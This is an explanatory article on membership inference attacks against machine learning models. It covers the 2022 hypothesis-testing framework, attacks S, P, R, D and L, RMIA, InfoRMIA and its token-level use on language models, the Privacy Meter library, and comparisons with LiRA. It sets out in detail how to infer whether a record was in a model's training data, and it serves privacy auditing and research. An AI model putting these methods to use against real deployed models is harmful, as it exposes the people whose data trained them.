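# Membership inference attacks by Reza Shokri and colleagues: the 2022 hypothesis-testing framework and RMIA

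## What does a membership inference attack measure, and what did the 2022 paper change?

A membership inference attack is a test that guesses whether a given record was in the training set of a machine learning model. The record might be a photograph, a hospital stay or one shopper's purchases. Researchers score such tests with a game, which Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a survey of privacy games, trace to a 2018 paper by Samuel Yeom and colleagues. One round goes like this:

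1. A challenger draws a training set at random from a large pool of data and trains a model on it. This is the target model.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads the challenger picks a record from the training set (a member), on tails a fresh record from the pool (a non-member).
3. The attacker gets the record and access to the model, and guesses how the coin fell.

An attacker who ignored the model would be right half the time. Any accuracy above that comes from information the model leaks, provided that members and non-members come from the same source. If every member were a photo from 2020 and every non-member a photo from 2024, the attacker could tell them apart by date without using the model.

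Most attacks give each record a score and classify it as a member if the score passes a threshold. The true-positive rate (TPR), or power, is the share of members that the attack classifies correctly. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it classifies as members. A looser threshold raises both. The ROC curve plots TPR against FPR over all thresholds, and the area under it, the AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. Researchers disagree about how much weight to give the low-FPR end of the curve.

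The idea came from genomics. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, detected one person's DNA in a pooled sample by checking whether that person's genes were closer to the pool than to a reference population. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) brought the idea to machine learning in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. In their attack, the attacker trains reference models, which they called shadow models, on similar data and therefore knows what is in those models' training sets. Membership can itself be sensitive, since a patient's presence in the training data of a model about one disease suggests that the patient has it. Auditors also use the attack to gauge leakage. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates Europe's privacy regulators, lists membership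 inference in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) among the tests that regulators may weigh when a developer claims that a model is anonymous. The opinion adds that passing a test is evidence only of resistance to the attacks tried.

### A test with its threshold set in advance

By 2021 there were many attacks, and their reported success rates rested on different assumptions about what the attacker knew. Ye, Maddi and colleagues (2021), in *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, put them into one form, that of a statistical hypothesis test. (The paper appeared at the CCS security conference in 2022, hence its usual date. Reza Shokri, by then at the National University of Singapore, is its last author.)

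The null hypothesis is that the record was not in the training set. The evidence against it is the model's loss on the record, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the record's label. Training pushes the loss down on the records in the training set, so an unusually low loss points to membership. The attack rejects the null hypothesis, and calls the record a member, when

$$\ell(\theta, z) \le c_\alpha(\theta, z)$$

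where θ is the target model, z the record with its label, ℓ the loss, and α the false-positive rate that the attacker will accept. To find the threshold c, the attacker simulates "out worlds", cases in which the record played no part in training, and picks the value that a share α of the losses fall below:

$$\Pr_{\text{out}}\left[\,\ell(\theta, z) \le c_\alpha(\theta, z)\,\right] = \alpha$$

With 1,000 simulated losses and a target false positive rate of 5%, the threshold is roughly the 50th-lowest loss. To set it, the attacker needs only OUT models, which are reference models trained without the record. LiRA, the rival attack from *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), also runs a hypothesis test, but in its full form it estimates losses both with and without the record. *DIME* (2026), a paper on attacks against image generators, still starts from the same null hypothesis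 and compares a statistic with a threshold.

Earlier researchers mostly ran an attack at every possible threshold, then measured the FPR using records whose membership they already knew. Ye and colleagues object that a real attacker cannot do this. They set their own thresholds before using any evaluation data, with one exception. When the target FPR is smaller than one over the number of simulated losses, the threshold has to come from a smoothed curve, and for each experiment they tried four smoothing methods and reported the best-performing one.

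The paper's Lemma 4.1 partly explains why an attack would use the loss. Suppose that training produces a model θ with probability proportional to exp(−total loss/T), where T is a constant of the training method. Adding z to the training set then multiplies the probability of θ by exp(−ℓ(θ, z)/T), apart from a normalising factor. The likelihood of "non-member" relative to "member" is at most about exp(ℓ(θ, z)/T), so a low loss is good evidence of membership, and comparing the loss with a constant approximates the likelihood-ratio test.

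Ye and colleagues say that this explains why loss thresholds work but does not prove they are optimal, since the assumptions may fail in practice and the approximation needs a large training set. The proof also drops the normalising factor, which is the average of exp(−ℓ/T) over models trained without the record. This factor is close to 1 for an easy record and far smaller for a hard one, so when it is included, the right threshold varies from record to record.

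### Four games and five attacks

The formula does not specify which out worlds to simulate, because the choice depends on the question being asked. Ye and colleagues define four games, which differ in what the challenger redraws each round.

- **Definition 3.1** redraws everything: training set, model and record. The score is the leakage of a training method about an average record.
- **Definition 3.2** keeps one model throughout and redraws only the record. This suits a company about to release a particular model.
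- **Definition 3.3** keeps one record and redraws the rest of the data. The challenger trains one model with the record and one without, and hands over one of the two. The score is the risk to that record, averaged over the company it might keep.
- **Definition 3.4** keeps both the record and the rest of the data, so that only the randomness of training itself remains. With a worst-case record and dataset, this comes close to the setting of differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one record can change the result of training.

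Each of the paper's attacks builds its threshold from the out worlds of one of these games.

| Attack | Threshold depends on | Source of the out-world losses | What the attacker trains | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | The record's label | Random records with that label, on shadow models | Shadow models | 3.1 |
| P | The target model | Random population records, on the target model | Nothing | 3.2 |
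| R | The record | The record itself, on models trained without it | Reference models | 3.3 |
| D | The record and the target model | The record itself, on imitations of the target model | Imitations of each target model | 3.4 |
| L | The record and the exact training set | The record itself, on models trained on all the other members | New models for each record | 3.4 |

Attack S is a cleaned-up version of the 2016 shadow-model attack. For each label, it pools the losses of many random records on many random models to set one threshold, then applies that threshold to every model and every record with that label. In Attack P, the attacker runs population data (records from the same distribution as the training data) through the target model and uses a percentile of the losses as the threshold. Attack P requires no training, so it takes by far the least computation of the five attacks, but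 it still applies the same threshold to unusual and ordinary records.

In Attack R, the attacker instead trains reference models on random population data and computes the target record's loss on each one. If the target model has a much lower loss on the record than these models, which never trained on it, the record was probably in the target model's training set. The loss threshold for this decision doesn't depend on the target model, so the attacker can reuse the reference models against any number of targets trained in the same way.

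Attack D uses distillation to try to account for both. The attacker draws population records, replaces their labels with the probabilities that the target model assigns to them, and trains new models on the result. These models are meant to behave like the target model retrained without the record in question. In Attack L, for leave-one-out, the attacker trains on the exact training set minus that record. This requires already knowing every other member of the training set, which is a reasonable assumption for an auditor inside the company but seldom for anyone outside it.

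Scores from different games are not interchangeable, even when both are AUCs. Salem and colleagues point out that an average over random records can hide a much higher risk to outliers. *Some Targets Are Harder to Identify than Others* (2024) formally states that the game for an average record is the game for a single record, run over many rounds.

The same happens when the average runs over datasets, which is the difference between Definitions 3.3 and 3.4. Guépin, Krco and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Lost in the Averages*. They took 1,000 records from Adult, a census dataset, and generated synthetic data from them with a program called Synthpop. For each record they computed an attack's AUC twice, once redrawing the other records and once keeping them fixed. Of the records with an AUC above 0.8 in the fixed dataset, 94% were missed, meaning their AUC fell below 0.8 when the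 other records varied. The typical error was only about 0.07 of AUC, but averaging lowered the AUC of the records an auditor would want to find. For an image classifier trained on 10,000 pictures, the miss rate was 40%, and Guépin and colleagues suspect that the problem is worst for small datasets.

They also tried an attacker who knows the rest of the training set, much like the attacker in L. This knowledge raised the mean AUC from 0.601 to 0.792 in the fixed-dataset game, but an equally well-informed attacker in the averaged game improved only from 0.600 to 0.636. Anyone testing a strong attack in the averaged game would have concluded that the extra knowledge helped little.

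### How much the attacks find

Ye and colleagues run their main experiments on Purchase100, a dataset of shopping records in 100 classes. In setup II, the target models are small four-layer networks that classify 99.5% of their training records correctly but only 65.4% of new ones. (The paper gives the size of the training set as 5,000 records in some places and 10,000 in another.) This gap is a sign of overfitting, which makes membership easier to infer. Attacks S, R and D had 999 shadow, reference and distilled models respectively, and attack P had 1,000 population records per class.

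| Attack | AUC | Members found at about 5% FPR | Members found at about 30% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.754 | 6.6% | 57.6% |
| P | 0.756 | 6.6% | 59.2% |
| R | 0.808 | 20.4% | 73.0% |
| D | 0.831 | 18.0% | 78.0% |
| L | not given | 81.6% | 96.8% |

The AUCs are averages over ten target models, or three for D. The other columns come from 500 members and 500 non-members. All of these records were chosen at random, so R and D are tested here on records in general, although they are designed for questions about a particular record.

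Attack P matches S without training any extra models, which is useful when compute is limited. But neither works well at 5% FPR. S flagged 33 of the 500 members and 27 of the 500 non-members, barely better than random guessing, while R flagged 102 members and 25 non-members. D found 12 fewer members than R at this setting but more at 30%. Ye and colleagues attribute D's weakness at low FPR to error in imitating the target model. That seems plausible, but a difference of 12 out of 500 is weak evidence for ranking the two attacks.

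The most worrying result is for L, which found 408 members at the same error rate, four times as many as R. The practical attacks missed most of what the models leaked. L has information that outsiders lack, so 81.6% is not the risk from a stranger with access to the model. But a developer who ran R and reported 20.4% as the model's leakage would understate by a factor of four what somebody who already held the rest of the data could learn.

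Ye and colleagues argue that D is the practical attack most similar in kind to L. At 30% FPR, D and L agreed on 80.4% of members, while R and L agreed on 75.4%. Most of that lead arises because L flags nearly every member at this setting, so any attack that flags more members will agree with it more often. At 5% FPR, R agreed with L slightly more often than D did (36.0% against 35.2%). The argument that D resembles L therefore rests much more on how D works than on these figures.

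### The records that only Attack R finds

Attack R finds more members than attacks S and P, but it also misses some that they find. To compare the three, Ye and colleagues trained 50 target models on the same training set, ran each attack on all of them at 30% FPR, and sorted the records by which attacks caught them on at least 80% of the models. All three attacks caught about 500 records. R alone caught about 450, while S and P caught about 125 that R missed. The researchers then measured how exposed the records in each group were by training 50 models with and without each record and running Attack L.

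The records that only R detected were the most vulnerable, with an AUC as high as 0.984 under Attack L. They also had higher losses than the other groups, which is why S and P missed them. In a made-up example, an eccentric shopper's record has a loss of 6 on models that never trained on it and 1 on the target model. Many ordinary shoppers have losses well under 1 even when they are non-members, so a common threshold has to be even lower, and P misses the eccentric shopper's record. R flags it because R compares the loss of 1 with the record's own loss of 6 on the other models.

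The records that S and P identified as members and R missed were less vulnerable under Attack L than records picked at random. Models that never trained on these records did about as well on them as the target models did, so the records' low loss was no sign of memorisation. S and P labelled these records correctly, but an auditor who used either attack to decide which people needed protection would have protected some of the wrong ones.

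Using Attack L as the benchmark gives Attack R an advantage, because both judge a record against models trained without it. Ye and colleagues also left Attack D out of this analysis for lack of computing power. Still, later work supports the broader finding that attacks differ in which members they detect. In *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found minimal overlap among the members that Attack R, LiRA and a third attack detected on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, all at 10% FPR. In another test, three runs of one older attack that differed only in their random seeds also detected largely different members. They conclude that an audit with a single attack, however good its score, can miss people whom a weaker attack would expose.

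A record's exposure also depends on its neighbours. Ye and colleagues took a highly vulnerable record and compared the models on which attack R detected it with those on which it did not. The average loss over the training set was about the same in both groups, but the loss on the training records most similar to the vulnerable one differed sharply. They examined only two records this way, so the evidence is tentative, but it fits what Guépin and colleagues later saw when they changed the dataset around a record. It also suggests that an attacker might get most of the benefit of attack L by reproducing only the neighbours, though Ye and colleagues left that question open.

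### Where tailored thresholds stop helping

The advantage of R and D over the simpler attacks depends heavily on the target model. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, the target models classified over 97% of their training images correctly and at most about 20% of new ones. With overfitting that severe, any threshold works well, and all four practical attacks scored between 0.957 and 0.964 with 2,500 training images and between 0.936 and 0.945 with 5,000. D scored lowest both times.

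MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, is the other extreme. The models did nearly as well on new digits as on the ones they were trained on, and S and P scored 0.50, no better than chance. R scored 0.557 and 0.551 in the two setups, and D scored 0.549 and 0.544. These scores are above chance, but too low to identify many members with confidence. A tailored threshold seems to help mainly between these extremes, where a model has memorised only some of its training records.

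Attack D is the hardest of the practical attacks to justify. On Purchase100, its AUC was 0.023 higher than Attack R's, but it required training 999 new models for each target model, which is why its scores are based on three targets. It also assumes that the imitation models retain what the target learned from the rest of the training set but nothing about the record being tested. Ye and colleagues argue for this assumption but cannot guarantee it.

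R needs less computation because its reference models can be reused, but it still needs a lot. Its AUC on Purchase100 rose quickly as the number of reference models grew from 10 and levelled off before 200. Each reference model takes as much training as the target, so training that many is infeasible when the target is large. In *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023) aimed to reduce this computation with RMIA, which uses population records alongside reference models and can run with only one reference model.

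## How does RMIA decide whether a record was in the training set?

RMIA, short for Robust Membership Inference Attack, compares the target model with reference models, as Attack R does, and the record with other records, as Attack P does. Attack P flags records that are easy for any model. Attack R avoids that mistake, but it doesn't measure how large a difference between models is normal. If the target model trained for longer than the reference models, it may be more confident about every record, including those it wasn't trained on, and Attack R would then flag too many.

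Zarifzadeh and colleagues split the null hypothesis, that the record x was not in the training set, into many possible worlds. In each one, a different record z from the population took x's place. For each z, RMIA estimates whether the target model is more likely to have come from training with x or with z. It classifies x as a member if training with x is the more likely origin of the model for a large enough share of the z records.

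### The ratio for one pair of records

For a single z, the comparison is a likelihood ratio:

$$LR_\theta(x,z)=\frac{\Pr(\theta\mid x)}{\Pr(\theta\mid z)}$$

Pr(θ|x) is the probability that training produces the target model θ when x is in the training set and the rest of the set is random. Nobody can compute this directly for a large neural network. Bayes' rule replaces it with Pr(x|θ)·Pr(θ)/Pr(x), and since Pr(θ) appears above and below the line, it cancels:

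$$LR_\theta(x,z)=\frac{\Pr(x\mid\theta)\,/\,\Pr(x)}{\Pr(z\mid\theta)\,/\,\Pr(z)}$$

Pr(x|θ) is the target model's confidence in the correct label of x, a number between 0 and 1. The loss in the 2022 attacks is usually the negative logarithm of this number, so low loss means high confidence.

Pr(x) is the average confidence in x's correct label over many reference models, not how common x is in the data. It is close to 1 for an easy record and close to 0 for a hard one. Pr(x|θ)/Pr(x) therefore measures how much more confident the target model is about x than similar models usually are, and the full ratio compares that increase with the increase for z.

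A classifier gives the probability of a label for a given picture, not the probability of the record, so the formula is partly a modelling choice. The exact definition of confidence matters little. Zarifzadeh and colleagues tried four ways of calculating it on CIFAR-10, and the AUC stayed between 0.686 and 0.692.

They also tried estimating Pr(θ|x)/Pr(θ|z) without Bayes' rule, by fitting bell curves to the outputs of models trained with x but not z, and of models trained with z but not x. This direct method did slightly better with 64 reference models, but with four, the Bayes version did better on every dataset, with a 6.6% higher AUC on CIFAR-10. The direct method also needs models trained specifically for each pair of records, so they chose the Bayes version.

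The score of x is the share of population records that it beats by a factor of at least γ:

$$\text{Score}(x;\theta)=\Pr_{z}\left[\,LR_\theta(x,z)\ge\gamma\,\right]$$

The attacker sets γ to 1 or more and calls x a member if the score reaches a second threshold, β. In this notation, Attack P is the special case in which every record has the same Pr(x) and γ is 1. Attack R uses the comparison with reference models but not z.

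### Running the attack

Before testing anything, the attacker trains k reference models on random samples of population data, arranged so that each population record is in half of the samples. The test of a record x then goes as follows:

1. Choose a set Z of population records.
2. Estimate Pr(x). In the online version, train k more models on random data plus x, and average the confidence in x over these IN models and the k OUT models. In the offline version, average over the OUT models alone and apply a correction.
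3. Divide the target model's confidence in x by Pr(x).
4. For each z in Z, divide the target model's confidence in z by the average over the k reference models.
5. Count the z records for which x's ratio is more than γ times z's ratio. (The formula above also counts exact ties.)
6. Divide the count by the size of Z, and call x a member if the result is at least β.

The online version requires training new models for each record tested, and Zarifzadeh and colleagues regard it only as a proof of concept. In the offline version, the attacker tests each new record by running it through existing models. The ratios in step 4 do not depend on x, so the attacker can compute them once for each target model.

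### Correcting for the missing IN models

In the offline version, none of the reference models were trained on x, but about half were trained on any given z, which raises their average confidence in z. The estimate of Pr(x) is therefore too low, which makes x's ratio too high.

The distortion is largest for hard records. Suppose the OUT models have an average confidence of 0.01 in the label of an unusual photograph, and the target model, which also never trained on it, has a confidence of 0.05. The uncorrected ratio is 5, which looks like strong evidence of membership, although a confidence of 0.05 is hardly a sign of memorisation.

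To correct for this, Zarifzadeh and colleagues estimate the missing IN average from the OUT average with a straight line, Pr(x)_IN = a·Pr(x)_OUT + b. They set b to 1 − a, on the grounds that both averages lie between 0 and 1. That range only requires a + b to be at most 1. Making it exactly 1 adds the assumption that if OUT models are already fully confident about a record, IN models are too. The mean of the two averages is then

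$$\Pr(x)=\tfrac12\left[(1+a)\Pr(x)_{OUT}+(1-a)\right]$$

Setting a = 1 leaves Pr(x) uncorrected, while setting a = 0 amounts to assuming that models assign probability 1 to everything they trained on. At a = 0.3, Pr(x) for the strange photograph rises from 0.01 to 0.357, and its ratio falls from 5 to 0.14.

To choose a, the attacker runs a practice attack on one existing model, using another as the reference model, and keeps the value of a that gives the highest AUC. An attacker with only one reference model practices on that model, using the real target as the reference. This takes no extra training. Zarifzadeh and colleagues chose 0.2 for Purchase100, 0.3 for CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 (a larger set of similar pictures), 0.6 for CIFAR-100 and 1 for ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs.

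These values are better understood as settings that work than as measurements of memorisation. The ImageNet models classified 90.2% of their training images correctly and only 58.6% of new ones, which suggests that training on an image raised their confidence in it, even though a = 1, taken literally, means that it did not. The best value can also change within a dataset. For CINIC-10, it was 0.3 for one set of models and 1 for another with a larger training set and different training settings. On CIFAR-10, the choice of a made little difference below about 0.5, but the AUC fell by up to 5.5% as the value approached 1.

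### A worked example

Suppose an attacker using a = 0.3 tests two records, x and y. For x, the target model's confidence is 0.95 and the OUT average is 0.40. For y, the confidence is 0.99 and the OUT average is 0.98.

For x, the corrected average is ½(1.3 × 0.40 + 0.7) = 0.61, so its ratio is 0.95/0.61 = 1.557. For y, the corrected average is 0.987 and the ratio is 0.99/0.987 = 1.003. The attacker compares both with five population records:

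| Population record | Target model's confidence | Reference average | Ratio | x's ratio ÷ this ratio | y's ratio ÷ this ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.978 | 1.59 | 1.03 |
| z₂ | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.667 | 2.34 | 1.50 |
| z₃ | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.600 | 2.60 | 1.67 |
| z₄ | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.021 | 1.53 | 0.98 |
| z₅ | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.875 | 1.78 | 1.15 |

At γ = 1, x scores 5/5 and y scores 4/5. At γ = 2, x scores 2/5 and y scores 0/5. RMIA ranks x higher both times because the target model gives x a much higher probability than the reference models do. Attack P would rank y above x because 0.99 is greater than 0.95, even though almost any model would give y a high probability.

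### What the population records add

For a single target model and a fixed Z, RMIA ranks records by Pr(x|θ)/Pr(x) alone. The score is the share of z records whose ratio is no higher than x's ratio divided by γ, so a record with a higher ratio can never get a lower score, and the z records can only create ties. Zarifzadeh and colleagues argue that attacks without this comparison with z lose power along the whole ROC curve, but the algorithm does not support that claim for a single target model. Any advantage over Attack R on one model must come from averaging the reference models' confidences and correcting that average.

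Comparing a record with the population records z puts scores from different models on a common scale. A ratio of 1.5 may be ordinary for a model that is unusually confident about everything but very high for another, whereas a ratio higher than those of 95% of the population stands out for either model. This helps when an attacker applies one threshold to several models or wants to set the threshold in advance.

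Ties also help to explain why the number of population records matters. With 25 of them, the score can take only 26 values, so many members and non-members end up with the same one. Zarifzadeh and colleagues varied the number on CIFAR-10, once with the online attack and 254 reference models, and once with the offline attack and a single reference model:

| Population records | AUC, 254 models | TPR at zero FPR, 254 models | AUC, 1 model | TPR at zero FPR, 1 model |
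|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.587 | 1.15% | 0.589 | 0% |
| 250 | 0.649 | 1.65% | 0.633 | 0.12% |
| 2,500 | 0.683 | 1.72% | 0.651 | 0.19% |
| 25,000 | 0.692 | 1.80% | 0.655 | 0.47% |

They conclude that 2,500 records, a tenth of the size of the training set, work about as well as 25,000. This is true of the AUC, but with one reference model, the larger set more than doubled the share of members found at zero FPR. Their main experiments used every non-member of the target model except x. An auditor with the training list can do this, but an outsider would have to draw fresh records and accept that a few might be members.

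The results barely changed with γ unless it was very high, as expected from the ranking argument. A higher γ lowers the scores, but the attacker can compensate by lowering β. If γ is too high, almost every score is zero. In the worked example, x and y would both score 0/5 at γ = 3. Zarifzadeh and colleagues used γ = 2 throughout because the attack then found slightly more members at low FPRs.

Testing several versions of each image improved the attack more. The attacker mirrors or slightly shifts the image, runs each version (18 by default) through the models, and counts x as beating z if more than half of the versions do. In the online attack on CIFAR-10, going from one version to 50 raised the AUC from 0.692 to 0.725, and two versions were enough for most of that gain. The share of members found at zero FPR rose from 1.80% to 3.25%. Offline, with 127 OUT models, that share rose from 1.73%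 to 3.22%. This is a factor of about 1.9, although it is described as fourfold in the paper's text.

### InfoRMIA

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA*, removed the ties by replacing the count with an average. Instead of recording only whether x beats each z, the new score averages the logarithm of the ratio over all of Z:

$$\log\frac{\Pr(x\mid\theta)}{\Pr(x)}+\sum_{z}p(z)\log\frac{p(z)}{p(z\mid\theta)}$$

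Here p(z) is the reference average for each z and p(z|θ) is the target model's confidence, with each set rescaled to add up to 1. The first term measures how much better the target model predicts x than the reference models do. The second measures how much the target model's confidences on the population differ from the reference averages. The score is continuous and does not need γ. With base-2 logarithms, the first term in the worked example is 0.64 bits for x and 0.004 bits for y.

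The second term is the same for every x when the model and Z are fixed. Like RMIA, InfoRMIA therefore ranks records for a given model by Pr(x|θ)/Pr(x), but without the ties. Tao and Shokri compared the two attacks offline with four reference models. Their targets included GPT-2 language models trained on AG News, a set of news articles.

| Dataset | Population records | AUC, RMIA | AUC, InfoRMIA | TPR at 0.1% FPR, RMIA | TPR at 0.1% FPR, InfoRMIA |
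|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 100 | 0.857 | 0.878 | 0% | 12.0% |
| AG News | 1,000 | 0.877 | 0.878 | 1.6% | 12.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 0.823 | 0.833 | 0% | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0% | 5.8% |
| Purchase100 | 1,000 | 0.531 | 0.575 | 0% | 0.3% |
| Purchase100 | 10,000 | 0.543 | 0.575 | 0% | 0.3% |

InfoRMIA's results do not change with the number of population records, as one would expect if the second term is constant. On AG News and CIFAR-10, RMIA's AUC nearly matches InfoRMIA's when RMIA uses more population records. The large difference is at low FPR, probably because of ties in RMIA's scores. If more than one non-member in 1,000 gets the highest possible score, any threshold low enough to identify members gives an FPR above 0.1%.

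RMIA can do better than the zeros on CIFAR-10. In the 2024 paper, offline RMIA with four reference models found 2.1% of members at zero FPR, using 18 versions of each picture. Tao and Shokri's software did not use altered pictures in training or in the attack. InfoRMIA clearly improves on RMIA in their setup, but its margin over a well-configured RMIA is probably smaller.

### Scoring single tokens

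Tao and Shokri also adapted the score to language models, which predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A passage of k tokens involves k − 1 predictions, which the usual attacks merge into one score. Token-level InfoRMIA scores each prediction separately. The token that actually comes next serves as x, and all the other tokens in the model's vocabulary serve as z, so the attacker needs no separate population data. Here the second term varies between positions and can affect the ranking.

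Averaging the token scores gave mixed results for detecting whether a whole passage was in the training data. Tao and Shokri tested it on models fine-tuned for one or four passes over AG News and over ai4privacy, a dataset of synthetic personal information. The averaged score had a slightly lower AUC than ordinary InfoRMIA in all four tests and found more members at 1% FPR in only one.

Tao and Shokri also tested their method on MIMIR, a benchmark for detecting the pretraining data of language models, with Pythia models of four sizes as targets. The only reference model was a small Pythia model saved after its first training step. At 1% FPR, the averaged token score found between 2.9% and 3.7% of members, depending on the size of the target. A simple attack that adjusts the loss for how well the text compresses found between 2.7% and 4.1%. At 0.1% FPR, the simple attack found far more members,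 0.9% to 1.3% against 0.1% to 0.3%. These figures do not support Tao and Shokri's statement that their method performs best at both error rates.

The token scores are more useful for locating what a model has memorised. In ai4privacy, two of the ten passages with the highest scores contained no private information, and private tokens had slightly lower scores on average than other tokens. An auditor who saw only a high AUC for whole passages could overestimate how much personal information the model had memorised. In AG News, by contrast, people's names were among the tokens with the highest average scores.

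### RMIA in Privacy Meter

The group distributes RMIA through Privacy Meter, an open-source auditing library. NUS (2020) announced an early version of the library as a way for companies to check whether their AI services were vulnerable to inference attacks. Ecosyste.ms' *privacy-meter*, a 2025 copy of the documentation, lists the RMIA paper first among the research behind the library.

To run an audit, the user specifies a dataset, a type of model, and the number of target and reference models in a configuration file. Privacy Meter trains the models or loads existing ones, then produces an ROC curve for each target and an average over all of them. Its configuration guide, *Configs*, lists two attacks, RMIA and a simpler one that uses only the loss. The audit tests equal numbers of members and non-members.

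Privacy Meter implements only the offline version of RMIA, for practical reasons, according to Tao and Shokri. An auditor can therefore train the reference models once and then test any number of records, but has to choose a value for a. Tao and Shokri used the library for their own comparison partly because some other implementations of RMIA are incorrect. Outside the group's software, Melis et al. (2025) include RMIA alongside LiRA in PrivacyGuard, an auditing framework in Facebook Research's public code repository.

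## Is RMIA stronger than LiRA?

In its developers' tests, RMIA is stronger than LiRA when the attacker has only one reference model. With 64 or more, most of the evidence favours LiRA. In between, the result depends on the dataset and on how LiRA estimates variance.

### How LiRA works

LiRA stands for Likelihood Ratio Attack. The attacker estimates how confident models tend to be about a record when they have trained on it and when they have not, then checks which case fits the target model better:

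1. Train N reference models on random halves of the available data, so that each record has about N/2 IN models and N/2 OUT models.
2. Rescale each model's confidence p in the record's correct label to φ = log(p/(1 − p)). Confidences bunch up near 0 and 1, whereas φ can take any value and roughly follows a bell curve, or Gaussian.
3. Fit one Gaussian to the IN models' values of φ and another to the OUT models' values.
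4. Compute φ for the target model, and divide the height of the IN curve at that point by the height of the OUT curve.

$$\Lambda=\frac{\mathcal N(\phi;\,\mu_{in},\sigma^2_{in})}{\mathcal N(\phi;\,\mu_{out},\sigma^2_{out})}$$

Suppose the OUT models average φ = 0 (a confidence of 50%), the IN models average 4 (98%), and the target model gives 3 (95%). If both curves have a standard deviation of 1, the ratio is about 55, which is strong evidence of membership. If both have a standard deviation of 2, the ratio is only 2.7.

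The attack therefore needs a good estimate of the variance, which is not possible with only a handful of models. When there are fewer than 64 reference models, *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* uses one global variance for IN models and one for OUT models instead of estimating them for each record. The released code does this by default. With 1,024 models, estimating the variances for each record helps a little, raising the share of CIFAR-10 members that LiRA found at 0.1% FPR from 7.9% to 8.4%.

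The same N models can be used to test every record in the pool, so an auditor who knows in advance which records to test can run the online attack without training extra models. An attacker who receives records one at a time would have to train more models for each, and so needs the offline version, which uses only OUT models. Its score is the share of the OUT curve that lies below the target model's φ. Attack R is nearly the same test, but it counts the OUT models' losses instead of fitting a curve to them. The fitted curve lets LiRA set thresholds for FPRs too low to estimate by counting.

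### What the attacks' developers found

Ye and colleagues made an early comparison on one CIFAR-10 target model, using 29 reference models. Attack R had an AUC of 0.697 and Attack D 0.704, both above LiRA's, though R and LiRA found similar shares of members at low false positive rates. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, which used 256 reference models, LiRA guessed membership correctly for 63.8% of CIFAR-10 records and 82.6% of CIFAR-100 records, compared with 60.3% and 76.9% for Ye and colleagues' attack. Each group found its own attack stronger, but the results are compatible if LiRA needs many models to work well.

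Zarifzadeh and colleagues then varied the number of models. The table gives AUCs averaged over ten target models. In the rows marked "127 or 254", the offline attacks used 127 OUT models, and the online attacks also used 127 IN models.

| Dataset | Reference models | Attack R | LiRA, offline | LiRA, online | RMIA, offline | RMIA, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.637 | 0.532 | – | 0.686 | – |
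| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.635 | 0.546 | 0.670 | 0.710 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 127 or 254 | 0.644 | 0.552 | 0.720 | 0.717 | 0.723 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 0.816 | 0.690 | – | 0.872 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 0.818 | 0.736 | 0.878 | 0.898 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 127 or 254 | 0.834 | 0.758 | 0.915 | 0.906 | 0.910 |

RMIA needs few models to get most of its power. With four, offline RMIA beats online LiRA on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With 254, the online attacks are almost level on CIFAR-10, and LiRA leads by only 0.005 on CIFAR-100. That lead contradicts the claim by Zarifzadeh and colleagues that RMIA "dominates prior work in all test scenarios". RMIA still leads at zero FPR, where it finds 3.2% of members on CIFAR-10 and LiRA finds 2.0%. On CIFAR-100 the figures are 7.8% and 7.1%, but they vary by two or three percentage points between target models.

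The offline LiRA column should be read with caution because, even with 127 models, offline LiRA scored below Attack P, which got 0.582 on CIFAR-10 without any reference models. Attack R, which is nearly the same test as offline LiRA, oddly scored 0.09 higher. Zarifzadeh and colleagues report that they ran the released code but could not reproduce the published offline results, in which LiRA was nearly as strong offline as online (7.1% of members against 8.4%, at 0.1% FPR on CIFAR-10). They add that two earlier papers show the same discrepancy, though Shokri co-wrote one of them (Ye and colleagues). Brännvall (2026), in *Exponential-Family Membership Inference*, got an AUC of 0.677 from offline LiRA with 64 reference models on a different set of CIFAR-10 models. RMIA's largest leads may therefore be over a version of LiRA that was not working properly. Its lead over Attack R with one reference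 model, about 0.05 on both datasets, is a safer measure of the improvement.

Another test covered attackers who lack data from the same distribution as the target model's training set. The target models were trained on CIFAR-10 and the reference models on CINIC-10, using the classes the two datasets share. With four reference models, RMIA had an AUC of 0.668, compared with 0.615 for Attack R and 0.552 for offline LiRA. But at 0.01% FPR, RMIA identified only 0.2% of members, down from 2.9% when the reference models were trained on CIFAR-10.

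### Do the population records explain RMIA's lead?

Zarifzadeh and colleagues credit RMIA's power largely to its comparison of each record with population records, which LiRA and Attack R don't make. For a single target model, however, RMIA ranks records only by the ratio r(x) = Pr(x|θ)/Pr(x). Comparing x with the population records z can create ties but cannot reverse the order of two records, so it can change the ROC curve only through ties.

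Lassila, Östman and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks*, reached the same conclusion from a different starting point. They approximated the Bayesian formula for the probability that a record is a member and obtained an attack called BASE, which ranks records by

$$-\ell(\theta,x)-\log\left(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{-\ell(\theta_k,x)}\right)$$

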